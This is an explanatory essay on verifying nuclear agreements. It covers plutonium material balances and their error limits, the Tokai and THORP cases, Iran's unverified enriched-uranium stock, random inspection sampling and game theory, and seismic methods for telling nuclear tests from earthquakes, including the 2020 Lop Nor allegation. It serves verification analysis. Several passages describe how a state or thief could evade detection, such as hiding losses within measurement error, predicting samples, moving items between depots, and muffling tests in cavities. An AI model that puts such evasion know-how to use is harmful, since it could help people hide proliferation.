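The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. By that measure, the 50 kilograms missing from the invented plant's books would be enough for six bombs. Whether the missing material should raise an alarm depends on how large the measurement errors are.

The typical size of an error is its *standard deviation*, σ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up:

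$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{opening}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{receipts}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{shipments}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{closing}}^2.$$

Suppose the plant measures its receipts and shipments with an error of 0.7 per cent, or about 56 kilograms each, and its two stocks with an error of 2 per cent, or about 8 kilograms each. Then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{8^2 + 56^2 + 56^2 + 8^2} = 80 \text{ kg},$$

which is 1 per cent of the 8,000 kilograms that pass through the plant in a year.

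If nothing is missing and the errors follow the usual bell curve, MUF will exceed 1.645σ in 5 per cent of years. The IAEA's advisers chose this false-alarm rate in the 1970s. For this plant, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms. A loss of L kilograms moves the whole bell curve up by L, so the probability of an alarm becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{L}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that an error is less than z standard deviations above zero. This probability reaches 95 per cent when L/σ − 1.645 = 1.645. The loss must therefore be 3.29σ, or about 3.3σ, which here is 264 kilograms.

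| Plutonium lost in the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 264 kg | 95% |

A loss of one significant quantity barely changes the chance of an alarm. To detect it with 95 per cent probability, the plant would have to reduce σ to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of its throughput. The invented figures are close to those of a real design. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the detectable loss at the large reprocessing plant planned for Rokkasho, Japan, would be 246 kilograms.

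### The IAEA's measurement targets

The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. For natural and low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms. The table applies the same test to the errors listed as expected for a whole balance in the IAEA's glossary. The last column gives the largest amount of material a balance can cover while the loss of one significant quantity still has a 95 per cent chance of causing an alarm.

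| Facility | Expected error | Largest balance |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant (low-enriched uranium) | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel factory (low-enriched uranium) | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel factory | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing plant | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Scrap store (plutonium) | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Waste store (plutonium) | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

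The expected errors date from the 1970s, and the agency still printed them in 2022. The agency also regularly updates separate targets for single measurements. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the latest version, distinguishes *random* errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from *systematic* errors, which affect a whole series in the same way. The difference matters a great deal for a yearly balance. Suppose the 8,000 kilograms arrive in 400 batches of 20 kilograms, each measured with an error of 0.7 per cent. If the errors are random, they largely cancel, and the total is off by about 3 kilograms. If the instrument always reads 0.7 per cent too high, the total is off by 56 kilograms, and repeating the measurements with the same instrument would not reduce that error.

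The IAEA once used the detectable loss as a working standard for large plants. It apparently dropped this standard in 1991, and Lyman suggests that the change could be seen as a way to conceal how poorly the accounts perform. The agency also uses cameras and seals, which may reveal someone removing 8 kilograms even if the accounts do not.

### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

Tokai also had a plutonium fuel factory, which started up in 1988. Its operators soon noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking to the inside of the *gloveboxes*, the sealed cabinets where they handled it. Specialists call such material *holdup*. By 1994, the factory's MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms.

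The operator and experts from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had built a system to measure the holdup in place. Its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or about 10 kilograms for a holdup of 69 kilograms. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the readings could not rule out that someone had taken 8 kilograms.

The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and take out the powder for chemical analysis. The operator refused until an American group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the factory, spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kilograms. More computing could not have settled the dispute, because the readings were biased. A treaty could shorten such disputes by setting in advance the MUF at which an operator must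 open the equipment.

### Weekly balances and the leak at THORP

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, although it may allow more time in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. A yearly balance is too slow for that. In *near-real-time accounting*, the operator keeps a running record of every item and closes the balance much more often, such as every week. Emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to measure or estimate the material while it is in the tanks and pipes.

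Spread over 50 working weeks, the invented plant's throughput would be 160 kilograms a week. The errors in a week's receipts and shipments would combine to 1.6 kilograms, so if these were the only errors, a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms would be detectable. But the two stock measurements still have errors of 8 kilograms each, which raise σ to 11.4 kilograms and the detectable loss to about 38 kilograms, unless both measurements have the same bias, which would cancel.

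More tests also mean more false alarms. With 50 independent tests a year at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 per cent. Keeping that yearly chance to 5 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent for each weekly test, which would raise the detectable loss to about 54 kilograms.

Weekly balances do little to detect a thief who takes 160 grams a week, or 8 kilograms a year. Adding up the 50 balances just gives the yearly balance, with its σ of 80 kilograms, because each closing stock cancels against the next opening stock.

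Experience with near-real-time accounting at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, was discouraging. In 2001 the plant's operator and Euratom, the European safeguards agency, described the system as fully operational. In 2005 the operator discovered that a pipe leading to one of the tanks used for the accounts had been leaking into a closed concrete cell for at least eight months. About 83,000 litres had escaped. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* says the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium, while Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kilograms. By either estimate, at least twenty significant quantities of plutonium had leaked.

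The swaying of a suspended tank had probably cracked the pipe, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The pipe broke completely in January 2005 and the leak grew, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Several leak detectors were not working, and the first warning came from the accounts in March, when the safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference. Confirming the leak took another month, and Lyman found no sign that Euratom had noticed it earlier. In its own review, the operator then said that the accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

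### Anomaly detection by machine learning

MUF is a single number for a whole accounting period, but a plant's instruments also record tank levels, flows and radiation throughout the day. A machine-learning model can learn from records of normal operation how these readings depend on one another, then flag those that don't fit. If the level in one tank falls and no other tank fills, the model can raise an alarm long before the next inventory.

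Such a model could also improve the weekly balance by estimating the material in the tanks and pipes more accurately. If it reduced the error in each stock from 8 kilograms to 2, the loss detectable in a single weekly test would fall from 38 kilograms to about 11. The loss detectable over a year would fall only from 264 kilograms to about 262, because most of the yearly error comes from receipts and shipments. A model trained on a biased instrument's readings would treat the bias as normal, as it would a theft that had begun before the training.

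The error rate of a learned detector is harder to establish than that of the MUF test. Real diversions are too rare to provide enough examples, so developers have to simulate them, and the measured detection rate may not hold for methods that nobody simulated. A state could therefore use the model only to search the records for contradictions, such as a falling tank level with no transfer in the books. The checker would then compare the two entries.

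### A bound and an error rate

A certificate for the invented plant could contain the ledger, the matching records of shippers and receivers, and the calibration data for the instruments. The checker could use these to confirm that MUF is 50 kilograms and σ is 80 kilograms, then accept the claim that the plant lost at most 50 + 1.645 × 80, or about 182 kilograms. This method sets the bound too low in at most 5 per cent of cases, if the error figures are right.

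The certificate could not show that nothing was lost. The books would look exactly as they do whether the plant lost nothing and its measurement errors added up to 50 kilograms, or somebody stole 50 kilograms and the errors cancelled out. A checker given only the books must give the same answer in both cases, however capable the generator is.

The operator also supplies most of the figures. Someone who removes 8 kilograms could overstate the waste by the same amount, and MUF would not change. Inspectors therefore measure some items with their own instruments, and their chance of finding a false entry depends on how many items they measure. The balance does not include material that was never recorded.

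### Iran's missing closing stock

The test also needs a closing stock, which the IAEA has been unable to obtain for most of Iran's uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to those sites since. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, estimates the stock of enriched uranium when the attacks began:

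| Enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 | Amount (kg) |
|---|---|
| Gas form (uranium hexafluoride), up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 |
| Gas form, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Gas form, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas form, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium in the most enriched group. At 60 per cent enrichment, that group contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

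These figures are an opening stock. The agency cannot give the stockpile's current size, composition or location, and it describes this as a loss of *continuity of knowledge*. Al-Monitor (2026) explains the phrase as losing track of material after going too long without oversight of it. Without a closing stock, MUF cannot be calculated, so a checker has nothing to test. Reporting Iran's MUF as 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would be wrong because it would assume a closing stock of zero, which nobody has measured.

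The agency's latest report, from 13 November 2026, is confidential. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. In March the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed much of the most enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan.

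*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, and that Iran wants assurances that nobody will misuse information about its programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

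If Iran reported that the bombs had destroyed part of the stock, it could record that part as a loss, and the accounts would balance exactly. Inspectors would still have to examine the bombed sites to check whether the entry was true.

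## Random inspections and the probability of catching a violation

When inspectors check a random sample of a declaration, the probability that they will miss a violation of a given size is known, so their record can serve as a certificate with a stated error.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose a state declares N items, D of them are false, and inspectors check n at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-D}{n}$ of them contain no false item. If the inspectors always recognise a false item when they check it, the detection probability is

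$$1-\frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If one of 200 items is false, inspecting n of them at random finds it with probability n/200, so a 95 per cent chance takes 190 inspections. If ten are false, the first inspection misses with probability 190/200, the second with 189/199, and so on. The product of these fractions is the chance that every inspection misses, and it falls below 5 per cent after 51 inspections.

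| False items among 200 | Inspections needed for 95% | IAEA planning formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 155 | 156 |
| 5 | 90 | 91 |
| 10 | 51 | 52 |
| 20 | 27 | 28 |

After 51 inspections without a discrepancy, a certificate could claim that fewer than ten items are false, with a stated error of 5 per cent. This error is the chance that a declaration with ten false items would have passed. The chance that this state is cheating is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the state was to cheat before the inspections.

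The last column comes from the formula that the IAEA uses to plan its samples,

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

rounded up, where β is the accepted chance of missing the violation. To find D, planners divide the amount of material they want to protect by the average amount in an item. If a store holds 200 cans with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium each, a thief has to empty ten to get 8 kilograms, so inspectors check 52. Krieger and Burr (2016), in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the formula never asks for more than three items too many in any case relevant to safeguards.

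*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a bigger weakness, the assumption that every item holds the same amount. If the thief could find eight cans with a full kilogram each, D would be eight and the formula would require 63 checks.

### Combining rough and precise measurements

A thief could also take a little plutonium from many cans. Inspectors would then be more likely to pick a can with something missing, but less likely to notice the loss. They therefore use quick, rough instruments on some items and slow, precise ones on others.

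In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) work out a sampling plan for a pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies. Each assembly has 96 fuel rods, called pins, and contains 2 kilograms of plutonium. The plan aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

| Instrument | Smallest loss it detects | Time per assembly | Assemblies checked |
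|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer that shows the glow of used fuel | All 96 pins | 3 seconds | 172 |
| Digital camera for the same glow | 29 pins | 1 minute | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 1 pin | 7 minutes | 379 |

A thief who takes 28 pins per assembly has to tamper with 14 assemblies. Only the scanner can detect this, and 379 scans have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the 14. A thief who takes 95 pins per assembly needs only five assemblies, but the camera can also detect this, so the 379 scans and 543 camera checks both add to the chance of detection. If the thief empties four assemblies completely, all 1,094 checks add to that chance.

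The plan would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic. Accepting a 50 per cent chance of detection would cut the time to 17 hours. The cheap viewer could not replace the scanner. In a pond of 2,000 assemblies, scanning 20 and checking the rest with the viewer would give only about a 3 per cent chance of detection.

These plans assume that the thief takes the same number of pins from each assembly. In one example of uneven theft, a plan designed for a 50 per cent chance of detection had a 91 per cent chance, but Krieger and colleagues leave open whether uneven theft is always easier to catch.

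### Drawing the sample jointly

The calculated probability of catching a violation no longer holds if the host can predict the sample, because the host could then make only those items compliant. Dresher (1962) considered a state that tampers with the items from which inspectors draw in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the American research institute RAND. The host also has reason to distrust the selection, because an inspector who wanted to see a particular secret building could claim that it had been picked at random.

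The two sides can avoid both problems by making the draw together. For a list of items numbered 0 to 199, the procedure is as follows:

1. The host commits to its list, so that it cannot change an entry after the draw.
2. Each side secretly picks a random number from 0 to 199 and sends the other a commitment to it.
3. Once both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its number, and the other checks it against the commitment.
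4. They add the numbers and keep the remainder after division by 200. If the host picked 137 and the inspectors picked 88, the sum is 225 and the inspectors check item 25.

If the inspectors' number is random, every item is equally likely to be selected, whatever number the host picked. The same is true if the host's number is random, so each side has to trust only its own random numbers. To draw 51 items, the two sides would commit to much longer numbers, combine them, and feed the result into an agreed program that shuffles the list.

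Each commitment should include the name of the side that made it. Otherwise the host could copy the inspectors' commitment and then reveal the same number after they reveal theirs. The sum would then always be even, and the host could give its false items odd numbers.

A harder problem is that one side must reveal last and so learns the result before the other. If the host sees that the draw has hit a false item, it could report a computer failure and ask for a new draw. In the example with ten false items and 51 inspections, one repeat would raise the host's chance of escaping detection from about 5 to 9.5 per cent. With unlimited repeats, it would eventually escape. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no fixed exchange of messages between two parties can completely remove this kind of advantage.

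The treaty therefore has to penalize either side for refusing to reveal its number. If the host misses its deadline, the inspectors could choose the items themselves. If the inspectors miss theirs, they could lose the visit.

A public *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, avoids the problem because neither state can withhold the number. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report by Patton and Podvig for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists beacons in the United States, Chile and Brazil that publish a 512-bit number every 30 or 60 seconds. The Chilean one uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. Patton and Podvig also suggest using the EuroMillions lottery. The parties would have to agree beforehand on the exact minute or lottery draw, or someone could wait for a convenient number. They would also have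 to trust the beacon's operator, so Russia would be unlikely to accept the American one.

### Inspection quotas and deterrence

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

Suppose a state has 600 deployed missiles, and inspectors visit its bases ten times a year, each time counting the warheads on one missile picked at random. If 60 missiles carry one warhead too many, the inspectors have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in a year and a 96 per cent chance in three years. If only six missiles carry an extra warhead, the chance is about 10 per cent a year, which would be far too low for a treaty that allowed only a few dozen warheads.

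The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on what the host could gain or lose. Game theorists study this with *inspection games*, mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a host that may cheat. The US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on these games in the early 1960s. *Inspection Games in Arms Control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how later treaties, such as the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, raised new problems for the theory.

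In a simple model from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a host gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if inspectors detect it. It does best to comply if the detection probability is above

$$\frac{d}{b+d}.$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, a probability of detection above 50 per cent is enough. In the example with ten false items among 200, that takes 14 inspections instead of 51. If the gain is nine times the loss, the probability must exceed 90 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, but the formula shows that a credible penalty can replace many inspections.

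### When to use the visits

Inspectors who can make only a few visits also have to decide when to make them. In a game that Dresher analysed, the host can count the visits and violates the treaty at most once. The inspectors catch the violation only if they visit in the period when it happens.

Suppose inspectors have one visit a year, and the host would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating undetected. If the visit is equally likely to fall in any month, a 1 in 12 chance for each, the host can wait until the visit is over and then cheat safely. If no visit has come before December, the host knows that one must come that month, and it complies. This plan succeeds 11 times out of 12 and never risks a penalty.

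In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspectors' best reply is to visit with probability 1/13 in each month from January to November and 2/13 in December. A host that waits until December to cheat then succeeds only 11 times out of 13, and cheating earlier does not improve its expected result. Uniform sampling is best only if being caught ends the cheating but brings no further penalty.

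For several visits, let b be the host's loss divided by its gain. With n periods and m visits left, the inspectors should visit in the current period with probability

$$p=\frac{s(n-1,\,m-1)}{s(n,m)}, \qquad s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}b^{\,m-i}.$$

For 18 visits in 52 weeks and b = 1, the chance of a visit is 33 per cent in the first week and 66 per cent in the last. A uniform schedule would give 35 per cent in every week. The model assumes that a visit catches any violation that week, but a New START inspection of a single site could not do that. A real host would also notice if the inspectors had used up their quota by October.

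Von Stengel also finds that inspectors do better if they announce the inspection probabilities in advance and commit to them. Otherwise, inspectors who expect the host to comply are tempted to save the visit for later, and the host can exploit that. If the inspectors are committed, the host complies as long as any visits remain.

The inspectors can prove that they kept to the schedule without disclosing the dates early. Before the year begins, they commit to a secret number. The host then publicly announces a number of its own, and the sum of the two determines the dates. Only the inspectors know the sum until they open the commitment at the end of the year.

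### Showing empty silos to satellites

Patton and Podvig apply random selection to a state that wants to demonstrate restraint without a treaty or foreign inspectors. In their example, the state has 300 missile silos and promises to load no more than 100. It publishes the coordinates of all 300, makes a secret numbered list of 200 empty ones, and publishes a commitment to each entry on that list. Every six months, it holds a demonstration:

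1. The evening before, a number from the Chilean beacon selects two of the 200 entries.
2. The state opens both entries, and anyone can check them against the commitments.
3. The same beacon number determines which of the two silos the state will show.
4. The next day, the state opens that silo's lid for commercial satellites to photograph.

A satellite may not be able to see into a deep, dark silo. The state could light the silo or leave the lid open so long that a missile is unlikely to be inside, since missiles and warheads need a controlled environment. It could also livestream the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo for satellites to photograph later.

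Suppose the state secretly loads 150 silos. Only 150 are then empty, so 50 of the 200 entries must be false. If those entries name loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of picking one, and four demonstrations over two years have a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one.

The state could instead list 50 empty silos twice, and every silo it showed would really be empty. To guard against duplicates, Patton and Podvig have the state open two entries, but these would name the same silo only about once in 400 draws. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries name different silos would solve this problem.

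A day's notice may give a crew that starts at once enough time to empty a silo. Patton and Podvig conclude that a day is too short, but they estimate that removing the warheads would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more. A shorter notice period would be safer, as would satellite images taken between the draw and the demonstration.

### Moved items, imperfect tests and missing entries

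The sampling formula assumes that items stay where they are. Suppose two depots each list 100 warheads, but the state has only 190 in total. If inspectors check the northern depot on Monday and the southern one on Thursday, the state can fill the northern depot for Monday and then drive ten warheads south. The inspectors would find nothing wrong, however many items they checked. To prevent this, they could visit both depots on the same day, ban all movement from the draw until the last check, or seal the items they have checked, as the IAEA does to avoid counting the same item twice.

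The formula also assumes that a test always detects a false item. If it does so only half the time, 51 inspections of the list with ten false items have a 75 per cent chance of detection instead of 95 per cent. False alarms also add up, as they do in weekly material balances. If each test has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 51 tests on a list with no false items have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The parties should therefore agree to retest any suspicious item with a better instrument before making an accusation.

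Finally, a draw can select only items on the list, so even inspecting all 200 would not reveal a warhead that the state had left off.

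## Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections a year each would accept. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three and the United States asked for seven. The inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious underground events, because seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake.

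Neither number came from a calculation. According to Time magazine's chronology, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, and the Soviet Union withdrew its own offer in 1961 because it suspected the West of wanting to send "NATO spies". President Kennedy's officials also disagreed among themselves, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later in 1963 left underground tests legal.

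The value of a visit depended on how many events seismologists could not explain. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports an early estimate that such events might lead to 100 demands for inspection a year, even counting only those as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. If inspectors chose among 100 events at random, three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of including a particular test, and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. If seismologists could explain 90 of the events, those chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. Better seismology could therefore have improved the chance of inspecting a test far more than four extra visits would.

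### Four ways to tell them apart

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. Both send out *P waves*, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, and slower *S waves*, which shake it sideways. A perfectly even push would produce only P waves, while a slip produces strong S waves. Real explosions also crack the rock and release strain stored in it, so they produce some S waves.

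Seismologists call a measurement that separates nuclear tests from earthquakes a *discriminant*. The simplest is depth. Nobody can place a bomb more than about ten kilometres down, so a deeper event must be natural. Seismologists estimate depth from the delay between the direct P wave and its echo from the ground above the source. In small events the echo is often too weak to find, and many earthquakes are shallow anyway. Location can also rule out a test, such as when the event was under the open sea and underwater microphones recorded no explosion. But *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995* (Ringdal, 1996) describes a magnitude 3.4 event with an estimated location about 100 kilometres west of the islands that hold Russia's test site. The estimate was so uncertain that the event could have been on land.

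Another discriminant compares an event's *body-wave magnitude*, $m_b$, which measures waves that pass through the Earth's interior, with its *surface-wave magnitude*, $M_s$, which measures waves that travel along the surface. For the same $m_b$, an earthquake usually has a higher $M_s$ than an explosion, partly because a fault slip covers a larger area and lasts longer than an explosion. This comparison fails for small events, whose surface waves are too weak to distinguish from background noise.

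The ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitude can distinguish explosions from earthquakes at lower magnitudes. Explosions tend to have a high ratio, especially at high frequencies recorded within about 2,000 kilometres. But a fault sends out waves unevenly, so an earthquake can look like an explosion at a station that receives strong P waves and weak S waves. Seismologists therefore average the ratio over several stations. They also have to correct for the rock along the path, which weakens P and S waves by different amounts.

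The *moment tensor* describes the forces at the source as a table of nine numbers. In simple cases, with m for the strength of the source,

$$M_{\text{explosion}} = m\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{slip}} = m\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal numbers add up to 3m for the explosion and to zero for the slip. A collapsing cavity gives a negative sum. The calculation needs good recordings from several directions, which are rarely available for small events. Many routine earthquake analyses also fix the sum at zero, so they could never identify an explosion. The parties would therefore have to agree on the analysis settings as well as the formula.

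### The data centre's screening rule

The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, runs the worldwide monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its International Data Centre sets aside events that look clearly natural, a step called *screening*, and leaves the others for states to examine. The centre does not declare that an event was a nuclear test.

The centre screens out an event if it is confident that the event was deeper than ten kilometres or if the surface waves were strong enough. The original rule for surface waves was $M_s > 1.25\,m_b - 2.20$, with a margin for measurement error. North Korea's first tests, in 2006 and 2009, produced unusually strong surface waves for explosions, and the centre later adopted $M_s > m_b - 0.64$.

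| Event | $m_b$ | $M_s$ | Old dividing line | New dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean test, 2009 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.4, so it looks like an earthquake | 3.9, so it looks like an explosion |
| Invented earthquake | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.4, so it looks like an earthquake | 3.9, so it looks like an earthquake |

The new line is safer for events below magnitude 6.2, but it leaves more real earthquakes for states to examine. How often it would miss a test is hard to measure, because the only declared nuclear tests since 1998 are North Korea's six. Even a rule that correctly kept all six could still miss up to 39 per cent of similar tests, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The experts who drew the new line had already seen two of the six.

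### Small, muffled and mixed events

The CTBTO (2026) states that its network can detect nuclear tests with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. For explosions in hard rock, a common formula is

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y,$$

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A 500-tonne test would have a magnitude of about 4.2.

Seismologists can detect much weaker events near places they know well. One method, *waveform cross-correlation*, searches the records for signals shaped like those of an earlier event at the same spot. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate that seismologists could use recordings of past tests to detect explosions of a few tons at known test sites. They would still have to identify what they detected, and Fyen and Ringdal (1993) observed that identification had not progressed as much as detection.

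A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method seismologists call *decoupling*. The table applies the formula to a one-kiloton test. The reductions for cavities come from a 2012 US National Academies report that Liang cites. The figure for tunnels comes from chemical explosions described in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026).

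| Where the test takes place | Reduction in apparent yield | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid rock | none | 1,000 tonnes | 4.5 |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 100 to 200 tonnes | 3.7 to 3.9 |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 25 to 50 tonnes | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| Cavity in salt | 70 times | 14 tonnes | 3.1 |

Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The Soviet Union once hid a test from foreign seismologists in a cavity at Azgir. Radioactive gas escaping through cracks in hard rock could still expose a test that seismometers did not detect, but thick salt layers seal better.

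Some seismic events combine signals from more than one source. North Korea's 2017 test registered as magnitude 6.3, and Scientific American's *Nuclear Bomb Test Moved North Korea Mountain* describes a magnitude 4.1 event about eight minutes later that may have been a collapse. If a collapse followed a test within seconds, the two signals would overlap. Tests can also set off earthquakes. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports 1,399 local quakes since the tests began, and seismologists would have to distinguish any small new test from such quakes.

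### Classifiers trained on past events

Machine-learning models can combine the discriminants or learn new ones from raw recordings. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) trained models to sort recordings from the Pacific Northwest into earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise. Deep neural networks outperformed older methods. They recognised earthquakes mainly by vibrations of 5 to 15 cycles a second around the S waves, and explosions by slower vibrations that begin with the P waves. These features partly match the P/S ratio. The researchers then added recordings from outside the region to the training data to make the models more reliable elsewhere.

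The model in *PRIME-DP* (2024) shows how a classifier can fail in a new region. Its test set there had 103 earthquakes, 244 explosions and 72 ground collapses. Before it was retrained by transfer learning, the model labelled every collapse an explosion. A model that made only this mistake would still be right 83 per cent of the time, so a single accuracy figure could hide the problem. After retraining, the model recognised natural earthquakes well but still mistook many collapses for explosions. The earthquakes it mistook for explosions tended to have high P/S ratios, or P and S waves that arrived very close together.

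The shortage of examples is worse in test ban monitoring. As with thefts of nuclear material, there are too few real examples of small, muffled nuclear tests to measure a model's error rate. Most explosions in regional catalogues are mine and quarry blasts, which fire many charges a fraction of a second apart.

### The Lop Nor event of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nor test site (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the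 United States to resume its own tests.

The CTBTO at first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On the day Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the data were not enough to determine their cause.

At this size, surface waves and depth are of little help, so the seismic evidence is mainly the P/S ratio. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found strong P waves compared with S waves, as in an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR that there was no strong conclusive evidence either way (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

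Even the location is in dispute. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, places the source beneath the test site. Osugi's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) puts the CTBTO's coordinates more than 100 kilometres from the site. SWP suggests that the second signal came from the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. Both events would then have happened in the same place, but the CTBTO's two positions are about 60 kilometres apart. The positions may be wrong by that much, since NORSAR could not determine the location precisely either.

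SWP also argues that the yield indicates a nuclear explosion. It multiplies the US estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, which gives 200 to 400 tons, more than permitted experiments would release. But this calculation assumes an explosion in a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to show. Without that assumption, the estimate is still 10 tons. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told Science that a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026).

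Other evidence has not settled the question. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the event. Rodgers and Bermudez report in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that satellite images neither support nor disprove the charge. The United States may have secret intelligence that strengthens its case, but on the public evidence an explosion is possible and a nuclear test is unproven.

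Seismologists can do much better with larger events in the same area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nor resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

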